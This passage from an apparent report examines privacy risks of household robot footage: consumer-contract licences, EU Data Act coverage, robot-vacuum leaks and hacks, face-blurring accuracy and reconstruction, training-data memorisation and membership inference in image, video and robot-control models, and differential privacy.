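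German courts have applied these rules to Facebook's terms, which gave it a transferable, sublicensable, royalty-free, worldwide licence over what users posted. After a consumer federation sued, the Berlin Regional Court held the clause invalid in 2012, and the appeal court upheld the ruling in 2014. Two years later Facebook had to pay €100,000 for rewording the clause without changing its substance. In 2018 a Paris court struck down Twitter's content licence, partly because it did not specify the permitted uses precisely enough. The German and French rulings relied on copyright rules that protect authors, so they would only partly help a robot's customer.

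A company could also argue that the footage is the price. The directive exempts a contract's main subject and the adequacy of the price from the fairness test if the wording is plain. Tau's openness would help it make this argument, but the Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly, and a right to keep video after the customer has left looks more like a side term than the price of cleaning.

### When the terms change later

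Customers who accept a contract today may be under a different one next year. For example, Chamberlain, which sells garage-door openers and home cameras under the myQ name, has new terms that take effect on 6 January 2027. Park (2026), in *myQ Terms of Service Change*, compared them with the 2023 version, which already gave Chamberlain a perpetual, irrevocable licence over content that customers shared through its services. The new licence also covers everything that myQ products capture, and it is "freely sublicensable, and freely transferable". A separate clause permits AI training. Customers who object can close their accounts and stop using myQ.

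Chamberlain told The Verge that customers volunteer their data for improving AI features and can opt out at any time, but the written terms provide only that the company "may" offer a choice about certain videos and certain models. GeekRadar's *myQ’s new terms widen what Chamberlain can do with camera footage* (2026) also found that opting out does not affect the licences over footage Chamberlain has already obtained or processed.

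Silence is poor evidence that customers accept such changes. In *The Company That Makes My Garage Door Opener*, Heer (2026) describes finding Chamberlain's email in a spam folder. The opener had come with the house, and Chamberlain's system still listed the previous owner. Heer had about a month to accept the terms or replace the device. The Ninth Circuit held in *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007) that a company could not change a customer's contract merely by posting a new version online, since customers have no duty to keep checking. An email is better notice than a web posting, though perhaps not for someone who never opened an account.

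The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, warned in a blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and tells them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) took this to mean that updating a privacy policy may no longer be enough notice. According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the FTC cited a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had changed its privacy policy, without telling customers or getting their consent, so that it could share their data with third parties. The settlement required Gateway to get customers' express agreement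 before applying such a change to data it already held, and to give up the $4,608 it had earned.

The FTC's post is guidance, so it does not bind courts, and it leaves room for companies that announce changes openly. Its main concern does not apply to Tau, which said from the start that it trains on footage. It would apply if Tau began selling footage from old visits after promising customers that it would not.

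### What the EU Data Act adds

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. They can ask the company holding the data for a free copy or tell it to send the data to another business. The company may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user, and a clause that takes away the user's rights under these rules has no effect.

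For a household that owned a NEO in Europe, the right would very probably cover battery readings, error logs and records of the robot's movements. Video is less certain because the access rules exclude "content", which the Act's preamble describes as material that users record, transmit, display or play, and which is often subject to intellectual property rights. Holiday films on a connected camera clearly fall outside the right. A robot's navigation video is a closer case, because the owner isn't trying to record anything and the images describe the product's surroundings, which the Act does cover. The copyright reason for the exclusion is also weak if the video has no author. Courts will have to decide whether the right covers navigation video.

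The contract requirement adds little protection for household footage. Video that shows people, or that a company can link to a customer's address, is personal data, so the company also needs a legal basis under the GDPR to use it. If the owner demands data about somebody else, such as a nanny, the company can hand it over only where data protection law allows it.

These rules might not apply to a service like Tau's. The Act defines a user as someone who owns the product, has a contractual right to use it temporarily or receives a related digital service. A customer who books a clean arguably meets none of these conditions, because Tau brings the robot, operates it and takes it away. The access rules also exempt most manufacturers with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, which would cover many robotics start-ups.

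### When the company changes hands

iRobot's customers have been through a change of ownership already. The company was worth $3.56 billion in 2021 and about $140 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Fortune (2025). Picea, its Chinese manufacturer and lender, took over all the shares on 23 January 2026.

In 2022 Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, said that the company did not sell customers' personal information and never would, according to The Robot Report. The takeover did not break that promise, at least literally, because Picea bought the company and not its data. iRobot's pre-sale privacy notice names iRobot as the controller, meaning the company that decides how to use the data, and the sale did not have to change that.

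Customers did get some new protection. iRobot (2026) announced a separate American subsidiary, iRobot Safe, to look after US customers' data and keep it apart from the company's foreign owner, Picea. The subsidiary has an independent board of US citizens and its own data security officer. This is a more serious arrangement than most customers of a failed start-up could expect, but the details come largely from iRobot, and Picea ultimately owns the subsidiary. The arrangement also does not stop iRobot from using the data in new ways. Lawyers at McCarter & English advised watching whether any new use is consistent with iRobot's earlier privacy notices.

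The word "transferable" would matter more if a company failed and sold its footage separately. US bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing on personal information, the company generally cannot sell that information in bankruptcy unless the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after appointing a privacy ombudsman. The policy has to be in force on the day the company files, so a struggling company that had already loosened its wording could sell more freely. The rule covers information that individuals supply to get a product or service. A customer's name and address plainly qualify, but footage of a guest seems not to, because the guest neither supplied information nor bought anything.

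## Why are faces left in the footage, and what would blurring protect?

A contract can limit what a company does with household footage, but it is little help once a labelling worker has posted a picture online or a stranger has got into the camera. Both have happened with robot vacuums. Redaction, which means blurring, masking or replacing faces and other identifying details, reduces what anyone who gets the picture can learn from it. Tau does not redact the faces its robots record. It could probably blur most of them for a few dollars a visit without making its robots much worse at cleaning. Blurring would help a guest more than the customer, whose name is on the booking.

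### What has leaked so far

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum took the pictures that labelling workers later posted online. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that the workers shared at least 15 of them. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) reports that they used private groups on Facebook and Discord. The pictures showed a woman on the toilet and a young boy sprawled on the floor. A labeller had put a black circle over the woman's face. Nobody at iRobot, at Scale AI or among the workers had hidden anyone else's identity, according to an extract from the original investigation published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

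iRobot relied on its testers' written consent. Half a dozen of them later gave MIT Technology Review their copies of the main agreement, which ran to about 1,300 words. Signing it meant acknowledging that the robot would capture video and images, and allowing iRobot to use them for "machine learning and object detection". iRobot also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from rooms where the robot would run. The agreement never mentioned that people would look at the pictures in order to label them, although iRobot said that tests involving labelling had extra terms of their own. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, thought the company had disclosed the recording responsibly but still objected that a contractor could export the images.

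Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, argued that the company had to share such images to train its object recognition. A labeller marking chair legs needs to see the chair but not the face of the person sitting on it.

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in October 2024 that strangers had taken over Ecovacs Deebot X2 vacuums in several American cities that May. An owner in Minnesota saw in the app that somebody else was using the live camera feed, and the robot then shouted racist abuse through its speaker. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other sites. But security researchers had already found a way round the PIN that protects the camera, and had shown that a phone about 130 metres away could take over some Ecovacs models by Bluetooth. It never became clear how many homes the intruders had reached.

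The flaws that came to light in 2026 exposed far more machines. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. He extracted the token that proved he owned that one machine, but DJI's servers accepted it for nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, giving him access to their live cameras, microphones and floor plans. Azdoufal reported the flaw instead of using it, and DJI says it has fixed the problem, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*.

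In July a researcher known as Tokay0 disclosed a similar flaw in SharkNinja's vacuums. A certificate from one machine gave access to other customers' camera feeds, home maps and wifi passwords. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that Tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one cloud region within 24 hours, and that about 674,000 machines responded to a test command. SharkNinja had received the report in March, according to CyberInsider, and fixed the flaw on 20 July, a week after Tokay0 went public. Vacuum Wars found no public evidence that attackers had used it against customers. In October Azdoufal also got into what appeared to be the whole active fleet of the robot maker Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that 13 million conversations were open to view, which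 face blurring would not have protected.

Blurring the images before labelling would have helped the Roomba testers but not DJI's customers, because Azdoufal's token gave access to the camera itself. To protect them, the vacuum would have had to hide faces before sending any picture. Even that might have failed on SharkNinja's machines, where the flaw let an attacker run code and so, presumably, turn off any redaction.

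### How software hides a face

Blurring software first has to find the faces. A detector proposes rectangles in each image and gives each a confidence score. An engineer sets a threshold, and the software blurs every rectangle that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more real faces but also blurs more things that aren't faces, such as clocks and dogs. Engineers measure this trade-off with recall, the share of real faces that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are faces.

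Meta's *EgoBlur* is a free detector for first-person video, licensed for commercial use. The second version draws rectangles around faces and vehicle licence plates without identifying whose they are. It has a separate default threshold for each of the five cameras on Meta's research glasses. Meta also tests it across skin tone, age, gender and country, since a detector that works poorly for one group would leave that group's faces exposed more often.

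Tracking then links the rectangles from one frame to the next. If the detector finds a face in frames 100 and 104 but misses it in the three frames between, the software can still blur the same area in those frames. This handles brief misses well, but it does not help with someone the detector never finds, perhaps because they appear only in profile behind a cupboard door.

Finally the software changes the pixels. To blur a face, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, used the formula

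$$I_{\text{new}} = M\,I_{\text{blurred}} + (1-M)\,I$$

where *I* is the original image, *I*<sub>blurred</sub> is a blurred copy and *M* is a mask that is close to 1 over the face and 0 elsewhere. The mask has soft edges, so the blur fades into the rest of the picture. A solid block is simpler and deletes everything underneath. The software can also paste in a synthetic face, which keeps the general look of a person. Zou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Life-Logging Video Streams Make the Privacy-Utility Trade-off Inevitable*, note that such methods often struggle to keep the invented face consistent from one video frame to the next.

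### One visit, 324,000 frames

A detector with 99% recall sounds close to perfect. The number of frames in which a face remains exposed is

$$\text{exposed frames} = c \times f \times t \times p \times (1-r)$$

where *c* is the number of cameras, *f* the frames per second, *t* the length of the visit in seconds, *p* the share of frames that show a face and *r* the recall. Suppose one robot has three cameras that each record 30 frames a second for an hour, which makes 324,000 frames. If 5% of them show a face, that is 16,200 frames. At 99% recall the software misses 162.

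The frames in which the detector misses a face during one visit would make less than six seconds of video from one camera. But a single sharp frame can identify somebody. If only one in a hundred were sharp enough, the visit would still leave one or two frames that could do so. A household with weekly visits would accumulate about 8,400 missed frames a year. To bring the expected number of missed frames below one per visit, the detector would need a recall above 99.99%.

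Real detectors can do a good deal worse. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its curators chose a free face detector, with 90.53% recall and 75.87% precision, over Amazon's commercial one, with 93.75% recall and 86.09% precision. In the example above, the free detector would leave faces exposed in about 1,500 frames and blur something that wasn't a face in roughly 4,700 more. These estimates are rough because the curators tested the detectors on web pictures, not a robot's video.

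Missed faces are also likely to cluster, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and a detector that fails on one tends to fail on the next. If a guest turns away at an awkward angle, their face may stay unblurred for seconds. Tracking can fill a gap that long only if the detector finds the face before and after it.

Hong and colleagues estimate that the blurring tool missed real faces in at least 100 million CommonPool images, which is under 1% of the collection. The curators also published the position of every face the detector had found, so that a user's download script could blur it. Anyone can switch the blurring off or use the positions to collect the faces. A robot company that blurs its training copy but keeps the original video and the face positions would have the same problem, because it would hold an index of the faces it had detected in its robots' footage.

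Cost is a weak reason not to blur faces in recorded footage. EgoBlur takes about 21 milliseconds per two-megapixel image on a graphics processor, so 324,000 frames take just under two hours. Renting the processor for that long probably costs a few dollars, and checking every fifth frame with tracking in between would cut the time to about 23 minutes. Blurring live on the robot is harder. Three cameras produce 90 images a second, which would take one such processor almost two seconds to blur, so the robot would have to skip frames or carry more hardware.

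### The operator's view and the training set

1X has promised to blur people in the live picture that NEO's remote operators see. This protects families against a stranger watching them at home, but it doesn't by itself change what 1X records. Blurring only the training set would hide faces from labelling workers but not from the operator. The table shows who could see a face that the detector had caught.

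| Where the software hides faces | Remote operator | Labelling worker | Intruder in cloud storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's live picture only | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Training copy only | Visible | Hidden | Visible if the company keeps the original |
| On the robot, before anything leaves it | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

An operator has to see that a toddler is there but doesn't need to know what the toddler looks like. A blurred face or plain silhouette is enough to steer safely, though erasing people from a live feed would be dangerous. That danger doesn't apply to a training copy, which the company can edit after the visit. Tau, which tells customers it keeps no sanitised copy, could therefore leave its operators' view unchanged and still blur or cut the footage that goes to its labelling vendor.

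### What blurring costs the model

The classic test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to train and compare image-recognition models. In work first released in 2021, Yang and colleagues found 562,626 faces, in 17% of its images, though only three of its 1,000 categories are about people. They then trained a range of networks on the original pictures, on versions with blurred faces and on versions with grey patches over the faces. On average, the correct label was among a network's five best guesses 0.4 percentage points less often with blurring and 0.7 points less often with grey patches. Networks first trained on the blurred pictures also did about as well as the others when retrained on four further tasks.

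For their main result, Yang and colleagues tested each network on the same kind of images it was trained on, so networks trained on blurred faces were also tested on blurred faces. The result may not carry over to a home robot, which would train on blurred footage and then meet people whose faces aren't blurred. The retraining experiments partly address this concern, as does CommonPool, whose curators got similar benchmark results from image-and-text models trained with and without blurring.

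Anonymization does more harm to models that have to understand people. Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, trained models to find people and estimate their poses. Ordinary blurring and masking substantially reduced the models' performance, especially when applied to the whole body. Replacing faces with realistic synthetic ones caused minimal loss.

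None of these experiments involved a robot doing housework. The closest robot evidence is about which footage is worth keeping. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Long and colleagues that trained a vision-language-action model on robot data together with first-person video of people. Adding the raw video made the model worse than robot data alone. Adding only the 975 hours out of 3,976 in which the camera was steady and a hand was visible made it better, though only by a percentage point or two. The study didn't test blurring. But for wiping a counter, the useful part of the picture is the hand, the cloth and the counter, so a company that dropped or blurred the minority of frames with faces would probably lose very little.

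The best test would be to train the same cleaning policy twice, on blurred and unblurred copies of the same visits, and compare the results in homes that were not in the training footage. Tau has the original footage and the robots, so it is well placed to run this test.

### Rebuilding a blurred face

Blurring spreads information around without destroying all of it. An ordinary blur averages pixels by a fixed rule, which software can partly reverse if compression hasn't removed too much detail. Newer AI models trained on huge numbers of faces can also generate a sharp face that fits the blurred patch.

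In *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?*, human rights researchers anlen and Ivens (2026) ran a published photograph of two children with blurred faces through commercial "refocusing" tools. The tools produced plausible faces, though not necessarily the children's own, because many different faces can produce the same blur. Even so, the results suggested age, gender, ethnicity and resemblance, which narrows the search for anyone trying to identify the children. A wrong reconstruction can also harm a stranger who happens to look like it.

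Video makes blurred faces easier to recover, since each second can supply 30 slightly different blurred views of the same person. The most consistent recommendation from the experts anlen and Ivens consulted was to cover people with solid blocks, which leave nothing to recover. Another suggestion was to replace the face with a generated one and blur that. When anlen and Ivens tried this on footage of a child crying in an ambulance, unblurring produced a picture of an older man.

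Human rights groups dislike black squares over faces because they remove the humanity from pictures meant to move people. Training footage doesn't have to move anyone, but a robot company may worry that a world model trained on footage full of black squares may learn to predict people with black squares for heads. This matters less for a model that only outputs movements, and where it does matter, the company could replace real faces with synthetic ones.

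### What remains after the blur

Faces are only one way to recognise somebody. Yang and colleagues warn that people and machines may still identify a person with a blurred face from height and clothing, and Zou and colleagues add gait, the way a person walks. Models trained on the version of CommonPool with blurred faces could still guess race and gender much better than chance, though this may be partly because the face detector missed some faces. Tau's depth data would also record a person's height and build, even if the company blurred every colour image.

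The room can also reveal who lives there. EgoBlur detects faces and licence plates, so a letter with a name and address on it stays readable. A detector will often catch a large portrait on the wall but may well miss a small, tilted snapshot on the fridge. Even with the faces blurred, the picture might show a school uniform or a house number. Zou and colleagues point out that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can now work out where a video was filmed from small clues across many frames. They are also concerned that recordings that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. Footage from a year of weekly cleans could show that a baby has arrived or that one partner has moved out, even if every face is hidden.

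Blurring protects guests, who never agreed to be recorded, more than it protects the customer. Tau knows the customer's name and address from the booking, so it can tell whose kitchen it is even if the face is blurred. For the customer, blurring helps mainly against outsiders, such as a labelling worker who sees a clip without the account details. Tau probably has no record of who visited, so once a guest's face is blurred, there may be little left to connect the clip to a particular friend or babysitter, unless somebody who knows them watches it.

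### The case for keeping faces, and two alternatives

A robot that works around people has to notice them, and seeing their faces helps it predict what they will do. Somebody looking straight at the robot will probably step aside, while somebody looking at a phone may not. Iravantchi, Krolikowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *PrivacyLens* that many detectors also use the face as an anchor for finding the rest of the body, and may misjudge a person's pose without it. At the moment, Tau's operators do most of this noticing. If Tau wants robots to work without operators, its models will have to learn to do it, which will strengthen the case for leaving faces unblurred.

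That justifies having some footage with faces in it, but it's a weak reason to keep the face of every guest in every home. Tau could film paid adult volunteers for tasks that depend on reading people, and use redacted household footage for scrubbing and vacuuming. Synthetic faces would also help. Iravantchi and colleagues swapped a template face onto people in their images and found that several common pose and face detectors still worked. A template would preserve the direction of the head, though probably not where the eyes were pointing.

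Hub Labs, a San Francisco company, removed faces from its HubEgo-100K training collection by cutting footage instead of blurring it. The collection, released in November 2026, contains 10,124 hours of video that 12,227 people recorded of their own work with phones on their heads, and anyone can use it commercially. AI models inspect one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents, screens and cards. The software makes a cut wherever an inspected frame shows a child, or at least two inspected frames in a row show a face or private text. Each cut also removes five seconds on either side. If only one frame in a segment shows a face or private text, Hub Labs withholds the whole segment. It also drops audio, location data and any task that involves caring for another person.

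Cutting is safer than blurring because it leaves no patch to reconstruct and no body in the picture. A cleaning company also wouldn't lose much footage. Suppose people walk into view ten times during an hour's visit, for 18 seconds each time, the same 5% as before. With the five-second margins, the company would lose 280 seconds, or just under 8% of the visit. The main weakness is that only sampled frames are inspected, so a guest who leans into the kitchen for one second has between a one-in-six and a one-in-two chance of appearing in one. The collection also suits some jobs better than others, since 83% of its hours come from workplaces, and a robot could not learn from it how to behave around a child.

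PrivacyLens removes people before the picture leaves the device. Iravantchi and colleagues paired an ordinary colour camera with a thermal one and a small computer that costs about $100. The software finds a rectangle around each person in the colour image and every pixel at about skin temperature in the thermal image, then deletes both areas. The prototype recorded an office atrium, a park and the living room of a family with three children. It removed all five kinds of identifying detail (face, skin colour, hair colour, gender and body shape) from 99.1% of the images that contained people, compared with at most 57.6% for software using only the colour camera. In a stricter check, where annotators could compare each image with the original, the prototype's figure was 97.8%, and in the living room it removed every face.

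These results are much better than blurring usually gets, but the prototype stood on a tripod, whereas a robot's wrist camera moves constantly and works very close to things. The prototype also ran at no more than eight frames a second, because export rules restrict faster thermal cameras. In one image it deleted part of a sofa that the sun had warmed, so it might also delete some of the warm plates that a dishwashing robot needs to learn about. Tau's operators couldn't safely work from a picture with the people missing, although PrivacyLens can also draw a stick figure or a silhouette in place of each person.

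## What does a trained model keep from the footage?

Tau cannot un-train a model, and how much that matters depends on what the weights hold. Deleting the footage would protect a household almost completely if nobody could recover anything about the home from them, but if someone could extract a picture of the kitchen, a copy would remain in the model.

Researchers have recovered near-copies of training pictures from image and video generators, mostly pictures that appeared many times in the training data. A model that only moves a robot doesn't output pictures, but an outsider can sometimes work out which recordings its engineers trained it on. Nobody appears to have published an attack on a model trained on footage from real homes, so any estimate of the risk to Tau's customers is an inference from other systems.

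### Extraction and membership inference

A model memorises a training example when its weights store the example in a way that lets someone recover or detect it. No large model can store all its training data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had 890 million weights and 160 million training images, or fewer than six weights per image. Most images can therefore influence the weights only slightly, and the memorised images are the few that influence them much more.

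Researchers measure what a model keeps by attacking it. In an extraction attack, they try to make the model output a training example or a near-copy, which could show a stranger the customer's kitchen. In membership inference, the attacker already has a recording and tries to work out whether the developer trained on it. This is a much milder breach, because it could reveal only that Tau had used the video, but it can detect traces too faint to extract.

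Membership advantage is the usual score:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}$$

Suppose a company trained on 100 visits and left out another 100. An attack that flags 60 of the used visits and 10 of the unused ones has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, or 50 points. Random guessing has an advantage of zero. According to *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025), researchers now concentrate on the true positive rate when false positives are rare, because it counts only the examples that an attacker can identify with confidence. Some also report the AUC, the probability that an attack scores a used example above an unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

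Even a strong attack can be of little use to a stranger. Suppose someone has pictures of 100,000 homes, and Tau has trained on 200 of them. An attack with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 140 homes and wrongly flag 998. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) concludes that most privacy attacks seem less effective in practice than a first reading of the research suggests. The same attack would be more useful to someone who cared about one home and already suspected that Tau had been there.

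### Photographs from an image generator

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) is the main extraction study. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures, and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. Different noise should lead to different pictures. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were almost identical, they suspected that the model had memorised an image and compared them with the original.

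Nasr and colleagues found only 109 near-copies of training images when they prompted Stable Diffusion with 350,000 captions. Of these, 58% were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. But Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images they tried. It also reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images, each of which appeared only once in the training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such images. They think Imagen memorised more because it had more capacity and trained for longer on a smaller collection. A robot company's collection is also likely to be small compared with those gathered from the web, so Imagen may be the better guide to what the company's models would keep.

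An outsider trying to extract footage from a robot company's model would lack several things these researchers had. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists what such attacks have relied on, including captions and access to the training set. Without the original footage, an attacker who generated a realistic image of a kitchen could not easily tell whether that kitchen existed.

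Knowing part of a picture helps an attacker a lot, however. Nasr and colleagues covered the left half of pictures and had small generators fill it in. The result was much closer to the original when the picture had been in the training data. The generators also leaked more as their picture quality improved during training, with the true positive rate of a membership attack rising from 7% to nearly 100% at a false positive rate of 1%.

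### Video generators and world models

*Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on four open video generators that take text prompts. The prompts were 500 captions from the most duplicated clips in WebVid-10M, a large public video collection. The researchers counted a generated video as memorised if any frame closely matched a training frame. By that standard, between 4% and 20% of the videos contained copied content, depending on the generator. A smaller generator that takes no prompts copied its training data in 45% of 1,000 videos.

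The researchers also measured copied motion by comparing how each part of the picture moved over three consecutive frames. Between 19% and 33% of the videos from the four generators matched the motion in a training clip. A generator could therefore reproduce a customer's gait even if the company had blurred every face.

Chen and colleagues measured these rates using prompts chosen for being likely to trigger copying, so ordinary use would produce far fewer copies. *VMDT* (2025), a benchmark for video models, found that generated videos resembled their training clips much less closely than generated images resembled their training images, and interpreted this as a sign of less precise memorisation.

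Membership inference also works on some video generators. *VidLeaks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who has a video but not its original caption. The attacker uses software to write a new caption and gives it to the generator several times. If the results resemble the video's most distinctive frames and are consistent with one another, the video was probably in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 5% of the training videos for a generator called Mira, 13% for AnimateDiff and 62% for InstructVideo. For AnimateDiff and InstructVideo, the training videos came from WebVid and the comparison videos came from a different collection, so the higher figures may partly reflect general differences between the collections.

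World models that generate video are similar to these systems. If someone gave one a picture of a customer's hallway and a command to go through the door, it would usually generate a plausible kitchen. If it had memorised that home, it might show the real kitchen, possibly with a person in it. This is a guess based on the experiments with half-covered pictures, and nobody seems to have tried it on a household model. If the company had hidden faces in the training copy, the model would be very unlikely to reproduce a clear face from that footage.

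*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes world models that predict images from those that predict only a compact internal state, or only what a planner needs. Models that predict only a compact state are safer against someone who sees only their outputs, though it is harder to check what that state contains. The survey cites 163 works, but none of the representative attacks in its overview extracts training data.

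### Models that output only movements

Given a picture of a sink, a vision-language-action model outputs numbers, such as how far to move the hand and whether to close the gripper. It cannot output a face, but it can still reveal something about the places where its training footage was recorded.

In an early experiment, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, trained simulated robots to reach a goal on a simplified floor plan. One robot kept taking the same detour even after the researchers removed the obstacles. They searched for the floor plan that best explained a robot's choices and recovered 95.83% of the plan on average. The attack assumed substantial knowledge of the simulation, and each robot had learned only one map. A policy trained in hundreds of homes has to cope with different layouts, so it should reveal much less about any one of them.

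Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent systems in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They trained models on about 200 demonstrations from each of four sets of benchmark tasks and held back a similar number. The attacker shows the model the recorded images and instruction, then compares the model's movement with the operator's. The two movements are usually closer for moments the model trained on. For OpenVLA, an open model, the attack identified 70% of the training moments at a false positive rate of 1%.

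Whole demonstrations were easier to detect because small signs add up over hundreds of moments. Measuring the smoothness of OpenVLA's movements was enough to detect them, without knowing what the operator had done. The same measure barely worked on another model, π0-FAST, but comparing its movements with the operator's commands detected about 97% of the demonstrations.

| Model | What the attacker examines | Training examples caught at 1% false positives | Advantage |
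|---|---|---|---|
| Mira (video) | Videos it generates | 5% | 4 points |
| AnimateDiff (video) | Videos it generates | 13% | 12 points |
| InstructVideo (video) | Videos it generates | 62% | 61 points |
| OpenVLA (movement) | Error in one movement | 70% | 69 points |
| OpenVLA (movement) | Smoothness over a whole demonstration | 98% | 97 points |
| π0-FAST (movement) | Smoothness over a whole demonstration | 3.5% | 2.5 points |

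The movement models were probably more vulnerable in these tests than they would be in a commercial service. Peng and colleagues trained them repeatedly on a few hundred demonstrations, which encourages memorisation, and did not test models trained on thousands of hours. The attack also requires the robot's own recording, which only Tau has after a visit, so an outsider could hardly attempt it unless the recording leaked. Deleting the recording therefore gives some protection against membership inference, even though the weights stay the same, but it also makes it harder for a regulator to check later whether Tau used the recording for training.

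It is less clear what someone could recover from the weights. *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, a 2025 study, describes attempts to reconstruct training images from models fine-tuned on collections of faces. Vision-language-action models often start from vision-language models, but cleaning doesn't require a policy to learn whose face is whose, which would make a particular guest hard to target. This protection would weaken if a company combined the policy with a model that predicts images, and some newer systems predict future images and movements together.

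Keeping the video on the robot does not remove the risk either. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own footage and sends the company only the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. Li, Ding and Zhao (*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots*, 2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced the same gradient as the hidden data. This let them rebuild colour and depth images of rooms in 120 simulated layouts. The attack needs the individual gradient, so it doesn't apply to finished weights, which mix the influence of many homes. It is also harder when one gradient combines many images. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, cites work on household reinforcement learning as evidence that such models can leak, so the household evidence still seems to come largely from simulation.

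### Why a weekly customer is more exposed

Repetition is the most consistent cause of memorisation in these studies. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in its training data, although they had deliberately searched among duplicated images. In a separate test they added pictures of random noise to a training set, and some reached the highest possible memorisation score after being inserted only twice.

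A household that books every week gives Tau footage of the same fridge, worktop and family photographs about 50 times a year, with thousands of similar frames per visit. The dishes and the light change, but copies do not have to be identical for a model to retain them. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes "template verbatims", training images that a generator reproduces largely intact, with some parts that differ and have to be masked out when checking for a match. A fixed kitchen with different things on the counter looks a lot like a template, though nobody has tested whether video from a moving robot has the same effect.

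Removing near-duplicates before training somewhat reduces memorisation. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 similar pictures from a set of 50,000, the number of training pictures they could extract from the model fell from 1,280 to 986. Webster found template verbatims even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Figure's filter for repetitive video probably reduces memorisation as a side effect. Tau hasn't said whether it uses such a filter.

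Repetition also gives an attacker more evidence to combine. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) reached an AUC above 0.8 with a set of only five examples. Someone testing whether a company had trained on footage of a home could use hundreds of frames. It would be harder to tell whether the company had used one visit if it had also trained on 40 similar ones, so deleting one visit does little for a weekly customer while the others remain.

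### Limiting what training can store

Differential privacy is a way of training that limits in advance how much any one entry in the data can affect the finished model. Luo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Video Activity Recognition*, give the standard definition. Let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness, and let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two datasets that differ by one entry. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

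$$P[M(d_1)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(d_2)\in S]+\delta$$

If ε is small, training with or without the entry is almost equally likely to produce any given model. The symbol δ is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000.

This also limits membership inference, because the true positive rate can be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of the training entries. With ε = 5, the limit rises to 99.3%. Real attacks usually do much worse than the limit, but a company that advertises ε = 5 guarantees very little protection against them.

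The usual method shrinks each training example's gradient if it is longer than a set limit, then averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to the limit. No single example can then change the weights much, and the noise hides the small change it does make.

The guarantee depends on what counts as one entry. If it is a single frame, the protection for a whole visit is far weaker. Imagine removing the visit from the data one frame at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a result by a factor of *e*<sup>ε</sup>, so after *k* frames the factor is

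$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\cdots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k}=e^{k\varepsilon}$$

Under group privacy, the bound for *k* frames is *k*ε, and δ grows as well. For a visit of 324,000 frames, even ε = 0.001 per frame, which sounds strict, gives a bound of 324, and a limit of *e*<sup>324</sup> rules out nothing. The real leak could be much smaller, but the company could not promise that it was.

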